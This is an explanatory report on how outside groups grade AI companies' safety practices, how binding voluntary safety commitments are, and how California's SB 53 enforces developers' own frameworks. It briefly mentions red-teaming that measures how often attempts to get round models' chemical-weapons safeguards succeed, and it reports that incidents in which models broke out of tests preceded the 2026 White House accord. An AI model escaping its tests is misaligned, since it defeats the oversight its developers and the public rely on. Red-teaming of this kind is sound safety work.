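A company can top a leaderboard of models even if it silences staff who raise safety concerns or abandons a promise about its next model, because neither affects the scores. Several groups therefore publish scorecards of the companies themselves. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. The institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and says it publishes the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

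### Grading behaviour, conduct and disclosure

Benchmarks grade a model's behaviour. For Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, researchers ask new models for help with chemical weapons, try to get round their safeguards, and publish the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That chance was 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026.

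A grade for conduct depends on how a company handles its models, such as whether it lets outsiders test them before release, while a grade for disclosure depends only on what the company tells the public. A company that fully described a reckless practice could therefore do well on disclosure and badly on conduct.

eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the index, which grades companies, does not certify how safely any particular model performs. A hospital choosing between two models would learn more from tests of those models, but a company's conduct would be better evidence for an official deciding how far to trust its promises.

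### Three scorecards compared

The AI Safety Index combines all three kinds of grade. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades only disclosure. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, grades the text of companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's method and scores.

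| | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index | SaferAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | July 2026 | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Graders | Seven outside experts | University researchers, mainly at Stanford | SaferAI's researchers |
| Companies | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| Criteria | 37 indicators in six domains | 100 indicators | 65 criteria in four dimensions |
| Weights | Reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit; domains count equally | One point per indicator | A set weight for each criterion; dimensions count equally |
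| Evidence | Public material and a company survey | Companies' own reports, or what the researchers could find | Safety frameworks only |
| Highest score | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest score | Mistral, 0.33 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Cohere, 8% |

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth campaign group Encode. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain and then averaged the six domains. The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous summer.

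| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No score | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No score | 0.33 | F |

Most companies improved slightly over the year, but since the winter edition of December 2025, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have received lower grades and only Meta has received a higher one. The comparison is imperfect because the institute has since added indicators on safety incidents and military use. xAI's fall partly reflects reports that people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. No company has received a grade above C+. In the first edition in 2024, Anthropic led with a C and no other company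 got above a D+, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

Small differences in these scores mean very little. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, full marks on that one would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score. Z.ai answered the survey and finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer it.

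The Transparency Index covers how a company builds a model, the model itself and how people use it afterwards. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Changes in method probably account for some of the fall, because the researchers revised the indicators and had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 and left them out in 2025. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first to last.

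SaferAI marks each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent and gives less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". OpenAI came second with 33 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 per cent, so most companies could improve a great deal without developing new practices. The leaders' scores had barely changed since mid-2025, when Anthropic had 35 per cent and OpenAI 33 per cent. SaferAI's 2024 ratings are harder to compare because they also covered system cards and research papers. The 2025 scores are out of date because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and SaferAI updated its ratings that July.

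### How a change of weights reverses a ranking

SaferAI weighted its four dimensions equally and placed Meta just above Google DeepMind. Someone might reasonably give safeguards (risk treatment) more weight than well-defined thresholds (risk analysis), by moving ten percentage points from risk analysis to risk treatment.

| | Equal weights | New weights | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
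| Risk identification | 25% | 25% | 23 | 22 |
| Risk analysis | 25% | 15% | 27 | 21 |
| Risk treatment | 25% | 35% | 20 | 27 |
| Risk governance | 25% | 25% | 15 | 11 |
| Overall score with equal weights | | | 21.25 | 20.25 |
| Overall score with new weights | | | 20.55 | 20.85 |

Changing the weights can move Google DeepMind above Meta even if neither company changes its framework. But no choice of weights could put Cohere above Anthropic, because Anthropic scored higher in all four dimensions. Before relying on a ranking, readers can check whether the higher company leads in most dimensions or in only one.

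The choice of indicators can affect a company's rank even more than their weights do. In the same month, xAI was among the leaders on Mamirov and colleagues' disclosure scale but came joint last in the Transparency Index.

### Watchdogs that allege specific breaches

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, compares what a company promised with what it did, rather than assigning grades, and publishes any breach it believes it has found. In 2026, for example, it alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required.

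An allegation that a company broke a promise does not depend on how scores are weighted or averaged. The company can respond by showing that the facts are wrong or that the promise meant something else, while an overall grade such as a D+ is hard to refute. A specific allegation may also interest a regulator, which cannot fine a company for ranking low.

This method favors companies that make few promises, because they have fewer to break. If watchdogs were the only source of pressure, a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less. Graders can counteract this by marking down vague policies, as SaferAI does.

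### Whether companies change after a bad grade

The best-documented effect of these rankings is that companies disclose more. After the first Transparency Index in October 2023, the researchers asked companies to submit reports for the next edition. Every company they assessed both times published something new, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training. Law and competition probably don't explain these disclosures, since companies made them in reports written for the index. But the request for reports may have mattered more than the low grades, and some of the new information was easy to provide, such as a statement that a company used no human labour to create training data.

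The AI Safety Index has drawn information from companies in the same way. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute welcomed survey answers from five leading companies as "a win for transparency". Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI was no longer among them.

Other changes followed criticism from graders but may have had other causes. In 2023 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, scored the safety policies that companies had sent to the UK government. Google DeepMind got 75 per cent and lost marks because it had not published a policy for managing growing capabilities. It published one in May 2024. But it had already said it was preparing one, and it published just before a summit in Seoul at which companies promised to produce such frameworks.

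Whistleblowing policies are a similar case. In July 2025 the institute criticised the industry because only OpenAI had published its full policy, and within a year Anthropic had published one too. Anthropic may have been responding to the criticism, but it may also have been preparing for SB 53, which protects whistleblowers. Five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks before the 2026 index, and the institute itself points to approaching legal deadlines in the US and EU as a reason.

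There is also evidence that rankings fail to hold companies to promises that become hard to keep. Anthropic's original policy, as GovAI describes it, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or eliminated pledges to pause, even though they were being graded at the time. Competition is the most likely reason, since some of the revised pledges depend on what rivals do.

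Anthropic remained first in the index, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C in July 2025 to B- a year later, although one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The higher grade is defensible because reviewers also credited the policy's detail and its provisions for outside review. But Anthropic's competitors could reasonably conclude that dropping the pledge had done it little harm. A ranking puts especially little pressure on developers in this situation, because the leaders can all keep their places if they retreat together.

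Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies try to avoid very low scores but see little benefit in very high ones. Their evidence is that all five Frontier Model Forum members in their index finished in the middle. If they are right, rankings discourage the worst practices more than they encourage the best ones. Even discouraging the worst practices depends on the company caring about its grades, and xAI's have got worse.

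### Evidence from restaurants and factories

Economists have studied public grading in other industries for longer. In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards, marked A, B or C, which restaurants displayed to customers. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. For years this was a standard example of disclosure working.

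*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the result using more hospital data. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same method showed a similar fall in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The rise in inspection scores remains, but it is weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens because inspectors may become more lenient when a low score drives customers away.

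The US Toxics Release Inventory provides better evidence that publicity can affect companies, though it uses no grades. A 1986 law requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the figures first became public in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

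Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45 per cent between 1988 and 1999. Publicity does not explain the whole decline, because Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Companies may also have reported some reductions that did not happen. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the readings.

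AI scorecards have fewer advantages than restaurant hygiene grades or factory chemical reports. Diners see the hygiene grade when choosing a restaurant, while few people look up the AI Safety Index before opening a chatbot. Factories must report in pounds of a named chemical, which anyone can add up, but AI safety has no agreed unit. The closest parallel is the gap between what factories reported and what monitors measured, because AI graders also depend heavily on what companies say about themselves.

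### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories included safety researchers and people who want faster AI development. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers also cited Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause. Within a week, the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures.

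One of the signatories was Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier. The two judgements are compatible because a company can be the safest of nine and still be unsafe. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic only a D+ for its preparations against existential risk.

The share price is not a good measure of whether the statement had any effect, because defenders and critics of Anthropic could each choose a date that suited them. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and the Associated Press reported that they closed 17 per cent higher on the first day. Fortune reported that they fell below $83 within a week, and by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above that price.

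Economists estimate the effect of news on a share price by working out how the share usually moves with the rest of the market, then looking for an unusual change when the news arrives. Anthropic's shares had no trading history before the statement, so there was no usual pattern to compare with. Hamilton could also average over many companies, which cancels out much of the chance variation, but here there is only one. At the first day's valuation of about $1.75 trillion, a 2 per cent loss would be worth $35 billion, but nobody could detect it among swings of 15 per cent or more.

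Investors may also have already known about the criticisms and allowed for them in the price. Some may even have found the accusation attractive, because a company winning a race to build self-improving AI could be very profitable. The statement might also put pressure on developers through people who own no shares, such as a researcher who turns down a job at Anthropic or a legislator who decides to support a stricter bill.

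Better evidence would be a policy change that Anthropic linked to the statement, either publicly or in internal documents. It would also help to know how many people accepted Anthropic's job offers before and after the statement, especially if the same figures were available for OpenAI and Google.

### Objections to the graders

Critics of scorecards can fairly say that some graders are also campaigners. One indicator in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is whether a company endorsed the institute's own October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. Another covers companies' engagement with AI safety regulation. Kulp (2025) reports in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that the institute's president blames a lack of regulation for the industry's poor results. A company might lose marks for opposing a proposed law that it sincerely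 thinks is bad.

The institute replies that it leaves the grading to independent experts, chosen partly because they have no conflicts of interest, and that it publishes the evidence it gives them. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the institute decides the grades, but the institute still chooses the indicators and the experts. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's grade.

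The other graders also have ties, which they disclose. SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it then ranked third of 12. Klyman, one of the leaders of the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed his work. SaferAI does the most to let readers check for bias, publishing more than 100,000 words of quotations and reasoning to support its 780 individual marks.

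SaferAI and the AI Safety Index both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they worked separately, because the index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and uses some of SaferAI's evidence.

Critics also commonly object that disclosure scores reward paperwork. IBM's 95 shows that it answered the researchers' questions, but a customer can't use the score to judge whether IBM's models are safe. Stelling and colleagues accept that much of this criticism applies to their own ratings. For example, they check whether a framework contains a commitment to set thresholds, so a company could earn the marks with thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model. A company with careful staff would score worse than a careless company if its written policy were less thorough.

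They reply that companies should put these practices in writing, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a policy they have never seen. That is a good reason to grade documents, as long as nobody treats the grade as a measure of safety. The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring what companies do, because it includes incidents and outside tests, but the institute admits that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

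Graders could reduce the reward for paperwork by giving full marks only for practices that someone outside the company has confirmed. The institute's 2026 survey took a step in this direction by asking companies about their financial and governance ties to each outside evaluator, so that reviewers could give less credit for tests by firms that depend on the developer's money.

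## When a voluntary commitment counts as binding

Whether a company can be made to keep a promise depends on the promise's terms and on who may act if the company breaks it. A poor grade may embarrass a company that abandons its promise, but can't force the company to keep it.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the developer to make. It is binding if someone other than the developer can establish a breach, and if the breach has consequences that the developer cannot waive. A commitment can be both voluntary and binding, just as a company can choose to take out a loan that the bank can then make it repay.

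### Five tests of a promise

| Test | A promise that passes | A promise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is it specific enough to break? | "We will publish the test results by the day of release" | "We will be open about our models" |
| Can an outsider detect a breach? | Anyone can see the date of publication | The company promises to protect its model weights, but nobody outside can inspect its security |
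| Does someone have standing, a recognised right to act? | A customer has the promise written into its contract | The company makes the promise to "society" |
| Does the sanction matter? | The company would lose more than it saved by the breach | The fine is less than an hour's revenue |
| Is the company unable simply to withdraw? | A change needs the other side's consent | The company can rewrite the policy on its website |

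If a commitment fails one test, passing the others may not matter. A heavy fine does not deter a company that expects nobody to notice, and close monitoring achieves little if the company can rewrite the commitment when it is about to break it. Most real commitments pass some tests in part, so they are binding to different degrees.

### When keeping a promise pays

A company that cares only about money will keep a costly promise if:

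chance of detection × sanction + expected reputational loss > cost of compliance

Suppose a developer has promised to finish its safety tests before it releases a model. Finishing them would delay the release by a month and cost $100 million. If the developer skips them, there is a one in four chance that an official will find out and fine it $40 million. The developer also expects to lose $60 million of business, after allowing for the chance that customers never hear about the skipped tests. Breaking the promise therefore costs $70 million on average (0.25 × 40 + 60), which is $30 million less than keeping it.

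Doubling the fine would raise the expected cost of a breach only to $80 million. Doubling the chance of detection would raise it much more, because customers would also be more likely to find out. If the expected reputational loss doubled too, the expected cost would be $140 million and the developer would finish the tests. Most voluntary commitments carry no formal sanction, so the expected cost of breaching them is entirely reputational.

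The developer may have a third option, which is to announce a revised policy. If that would cost it only $30 million in goodwill, it would do that instead of keeping the promise or secretly breaking it. The strength of a promise therefore depends on how much the developer would lose by taking the cheapest way out.

The condition doesn't account for managers who keep promises at a loss because they think they should. But it does help explain why promises to pause are fragile. A developer loses the most by pausing when rivals are close behind and have made no such promise, which is also when haste is most dangerous.

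The table applies the five tests to four well-known commitments. It does not cover general laws, such as those against deceiving customers, which may also apply.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2026 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Rarely | In part | In part, but the thresholds proved ambiguous | The dates are, the content mostly isn't |
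| Detectable | Mainly for public reporting | Mainly for publication | In part, but Anthropic assessed its own models | In part |
| Standing | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody |
| Sanction | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation and the president's displeasure |
| Hard to withdraw | No | No | No | No |

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models in search of faults, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, help people identify AI-generated content, and report publicly on their models. They also promised to research risks to society and work on its greatest challenges,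 such as climate change.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed how far the companies had kept these promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the commitments' own words, and searched for what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed in 76 per cent of cases, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises, which is evidence that the commitments do badly on the first test.

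The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, well above the average for the eight that signed two months later. Protection of model weights had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

The results for individual indicators are more revealing than the averages.

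| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report what people should not use them for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

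The compliance condition predicts roughly this pattern. Companies gain by keeping a promise to describe a model's abilities, because the description is also advertising. A programme to catch dishonest employees costs money, and outsiders can't easily see whether it exists.

The scores reflect public evidence of compliance, however, not how often companies broke their word. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Some may have had good security without disclosing it. The scores can also make companies look better than they should. The average for identifying AI-generated content was 92 per cent partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption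 on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. A company could also score well for something it would have done anyway.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that they fit the company's role. A promise to guard model weights means little from a firm that mostly uses other companies' models. They also suggest that each company report on its progress six months after signing. This would make broken commitments much easier to detect with little effort, but it would not give anyone the power to act on what the reports revealed.

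### Seoul and the late Gemini model card

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. They also promised to be open about how they did this, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

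The promise to publish a framework passes the first two tests, because it had a deadline and anyone could check whether the document had been published. The promise of openness had no deadline and allowed broad exceptions, and it led to the best-known dispute over the commitments.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and made it free to use within days, but did not publish a model card until mid-April. Critics found the card thin because it did not mention Google's own safety framework. Google had said that the launch was "experimental" and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including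 by outside testers.

Google has a reasonable defence on the wording alone, because the companies never promised to publish a model card on the day of release. Its argument that the launch was experimental is weaker. Members of the public who rely on a model need to know about its faults whatever the developer calls the release, and information published three weeks later cannot help them decide whether to start using it.

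The summit created no body to hear complaints, so nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and Google's critics could only seek publicity. In California, SB 53 is now clearer on this point. A company that called a release experimental would still have to publish a report unless it gave the public access mainly to test the model.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. This promise came closer to binding the company than most voluntary commitments because it tied a definite action to a stated condition. The company dropped the promise in February 2026.

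When explaining the change, Anthropic admitted that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.

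Anthropic also argued that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but found that they were prioritising competitiveness and growth.

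The argument about rivals is the most important. As GovAI explains it, a company that paused while others continued would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and less careful developers might take the lead. The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

Critics said that people had relied on the promise. Some said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly assured them that the policy bound the company, and that people had chosen careers partly on that basis. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, accepted that people could easily have got this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change a lot.

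The text of the old policy gives Anthropic a partial defence. The first version let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second went much further by allowing weaker safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI notes that this made all the commitments conditional in principle. It adds that many people still thought the promise to pause was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

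Anthropic's reasons justify revising the policy better than they justify letting that misunderstanding continue. Competition was an obvious problem in 2023, which is presumably why the policy had an escape clause. If Anthropic would pause only when its rivals also took precautions, it should have said so as prominently as it announced the promise.

GovAI was rather negative about the change at first but later became more positive. It reasons that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the escape clause, or dropped the promise openly and offered something else. GovAI prefers the third option, because using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added. This is a good argument for being honest about a promise the company no longer intended to keep. But the promise was weak, because Anthropic could choose any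 of the three options without anyone's permission.

Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had. It still promises to maintain them for chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, and to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. It has replaced some stricter promises with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it grades its own progress. These goals may be easier to check than a promise to pause, but they don't limit what the company can release.

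A developer that wanted to make a pause pledge harder to abandon could promise a year's notice of any change, apply changes only to models it had not started training, or require the consent of a body it does not control. Each would let the developer correct a badly designed policy but prevent it from changing the rules just as they became burdensome. GovAI suggests less demanding commitments, such as minimum spending on the roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing the most capable models.

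Anthropic promised at the Seoul summit not to deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Nobody has the authority to decide whether its new policy is compatible with that promise.

### The "morally binding" accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a short document also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models had broken out of tests. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes its call for "four layers of controls and audits". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

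The companies gave no dates in September. They agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
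| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent organisation assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

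The dates improve the accord by making it much easier to tell whether a company has broken it. On 1 January anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. But a company could meet that deadline by hiring a firm to examine very little, and Stan points out that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. The promise about the board is even weaker. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company that tried and failed would not have broken the promise.

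*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is its most serious defect as a commitment. Each company decides what counts as "robust" controls, and the auditors report to the board of the company that hired them. None of the accord's four layers requires anyone to publish the results.

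The accord also states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means a company that breaks it can expect criticism. Losing his favor could do more damage, because the federal government is a large customer for AI and controls exports of Nvidia's chips. But companies can't predict how a president would respond to a breach, because he might forgive allies and punish only opponents, and Trump's successor might not care about the accord.

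Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but are not among the accord's six signatories. The accord therefore does not fully solve the problem Anthropic described, that some rivals are not bound by the promises others make.

### Promises as drafts of later law

Defenders of voluntary commitments can accept all these weaknesses and still argue that the promises are useful. A few companies try a practice, and legislators learn whether it works and what it costs. Legislators can then copy the parts that work into a law and add the enforcement the promise lacked. Companies that already follow the practice have less reason to oppose the law, and may welcome it because it binds their competitors too.

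Safety frameworks are the best example, because companies published them voluntarily before California, New York and the EU wrote similar documents into their rules. Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped to inform all three, and although it has an interest in saying so, GovAI takes a similar view. Legislators might have acted without the companies' example, but they would probably have written something different, given how closely the legal duties follow what companies were already doing.

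The laws adopted the less demanding parts of those promises. The American state laws let developers decide when, if ever, to stop, and even the EU Code, which comes closer to a promise to pause, lets signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Voluntary commitments seem to work well as drafts of disclosure rules, but there is little evidence yet that they work for promises that would make a company lose its lead.

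Voluntary commitments meant to precede a law can also remain in place indefinitely without one. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* records that the Biden administration announced the 2023 commitments and said it would develop an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. The administration issued the order, but the government later rescinded it. The companies had said they would keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, so unenforceable promises that looked temporary in 2023 now have no foreseeable end at the federal level.

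Critics also worry that a promise can take the place of a law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the 2026 accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. The signatories say in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but they and the administration already disagree about how much remains to be done. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

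It is too early to say that the accord has displaced a law. Trump opposed new rules before anyone signed it, and Congress was already at an impasse. Better evidence would be legislators dropping a bill they had supported and citing the accord as a reason. For someone who prefers self-regulation, displacing a law would be a success. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and thinks it is in many ways a positive step.

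Illinois had voted to make audits compulsory before the voluntary accord, but that duty does not start until 2028. The accord could therefore give companies and auditors a year's practice. They might find out which records an auditor needs, how long the work takes and where companies resist.

Legislators can learn from these commitments only if the companies publish what happened, including what went wrong. Anthropic's account of its abandoned promise is useful because it shows that a legal duty triggered by a capability threshold may fail if nobody can measure when a model has crossed it. The six signatories could also help by publishing their auditors' findings and the minimum standards they have promised to have in place by 31 January. If they publish neither, legislators will have little to copy except the four headings.

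## Laws that hold developers to their own safety policies

Nobody had the authority to decide whether Google broke its promises from the Seoul summit. California's SB 53 gives the state's Attorney General that authority over one kind of promise, a large frontier developer's safety framework. The developer still writes the framework, but the state can sue if the developer doesn't follow it.

### How SB 53 makes a policy enforceable

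In the text reproduced by AGORA, the law works in five steps:

1. The developer writes a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, and decides for itself what to promise on each.
2. It publishes the framework, and must "implement" and "comply with" it.
3. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, or about whether it is following the framework.
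4. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
5. If it fails in any of these duties, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how severe the violation is. Nobody else can sue for the penalty.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run filters against bioweapons misuse whenever outsiders use its models, but a configuration error leaves the filters off for some customers. Before 2026, the company would mainly have risked embarrassment. Now it may have broken the law even if nobody misused the model, because failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

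If the company also wrote in a system card that the filters were always on, that statement could be a second violation. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse the failure to run the filters. An honest mistake would presumably reduce the penalty for that failure.

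A company can most easily escape an inconvenient promise by changing its framework. No official has to accept its justification for the change, and SB 53 sets no waiting period, so a company could apparently loosen a rule and release a model under the new version before outsiders had read it. The company is also the first to judge whether a change is material. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares every public version of twelve developers' frameworks with each developer's own account of what it revised, and outsiders can use the same method to check the company's judgement.

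Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The California State Assembly reports that they also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The penalty applies only to large developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that publishes no release report or makes a false statement.

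### Whistleblowers as a way to detect breaches

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in its paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides for no routine inspections, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

Employees may be the best of these sources, because they can know that the company skipped a promised test long before outsiders do. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a suspected breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, without having to show that the breach was dangerous. The company can't use a contract to stop them.

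An employee who claims the company punished them for reporting must first show that the report was probably one of the reasons. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. This demanding standard helps employees because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A court can also order temporary relief during the case and make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

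Large developers must also let covered employees report problems anonymously inside the company. They must send the person who made the report monthly updates and share reports each quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

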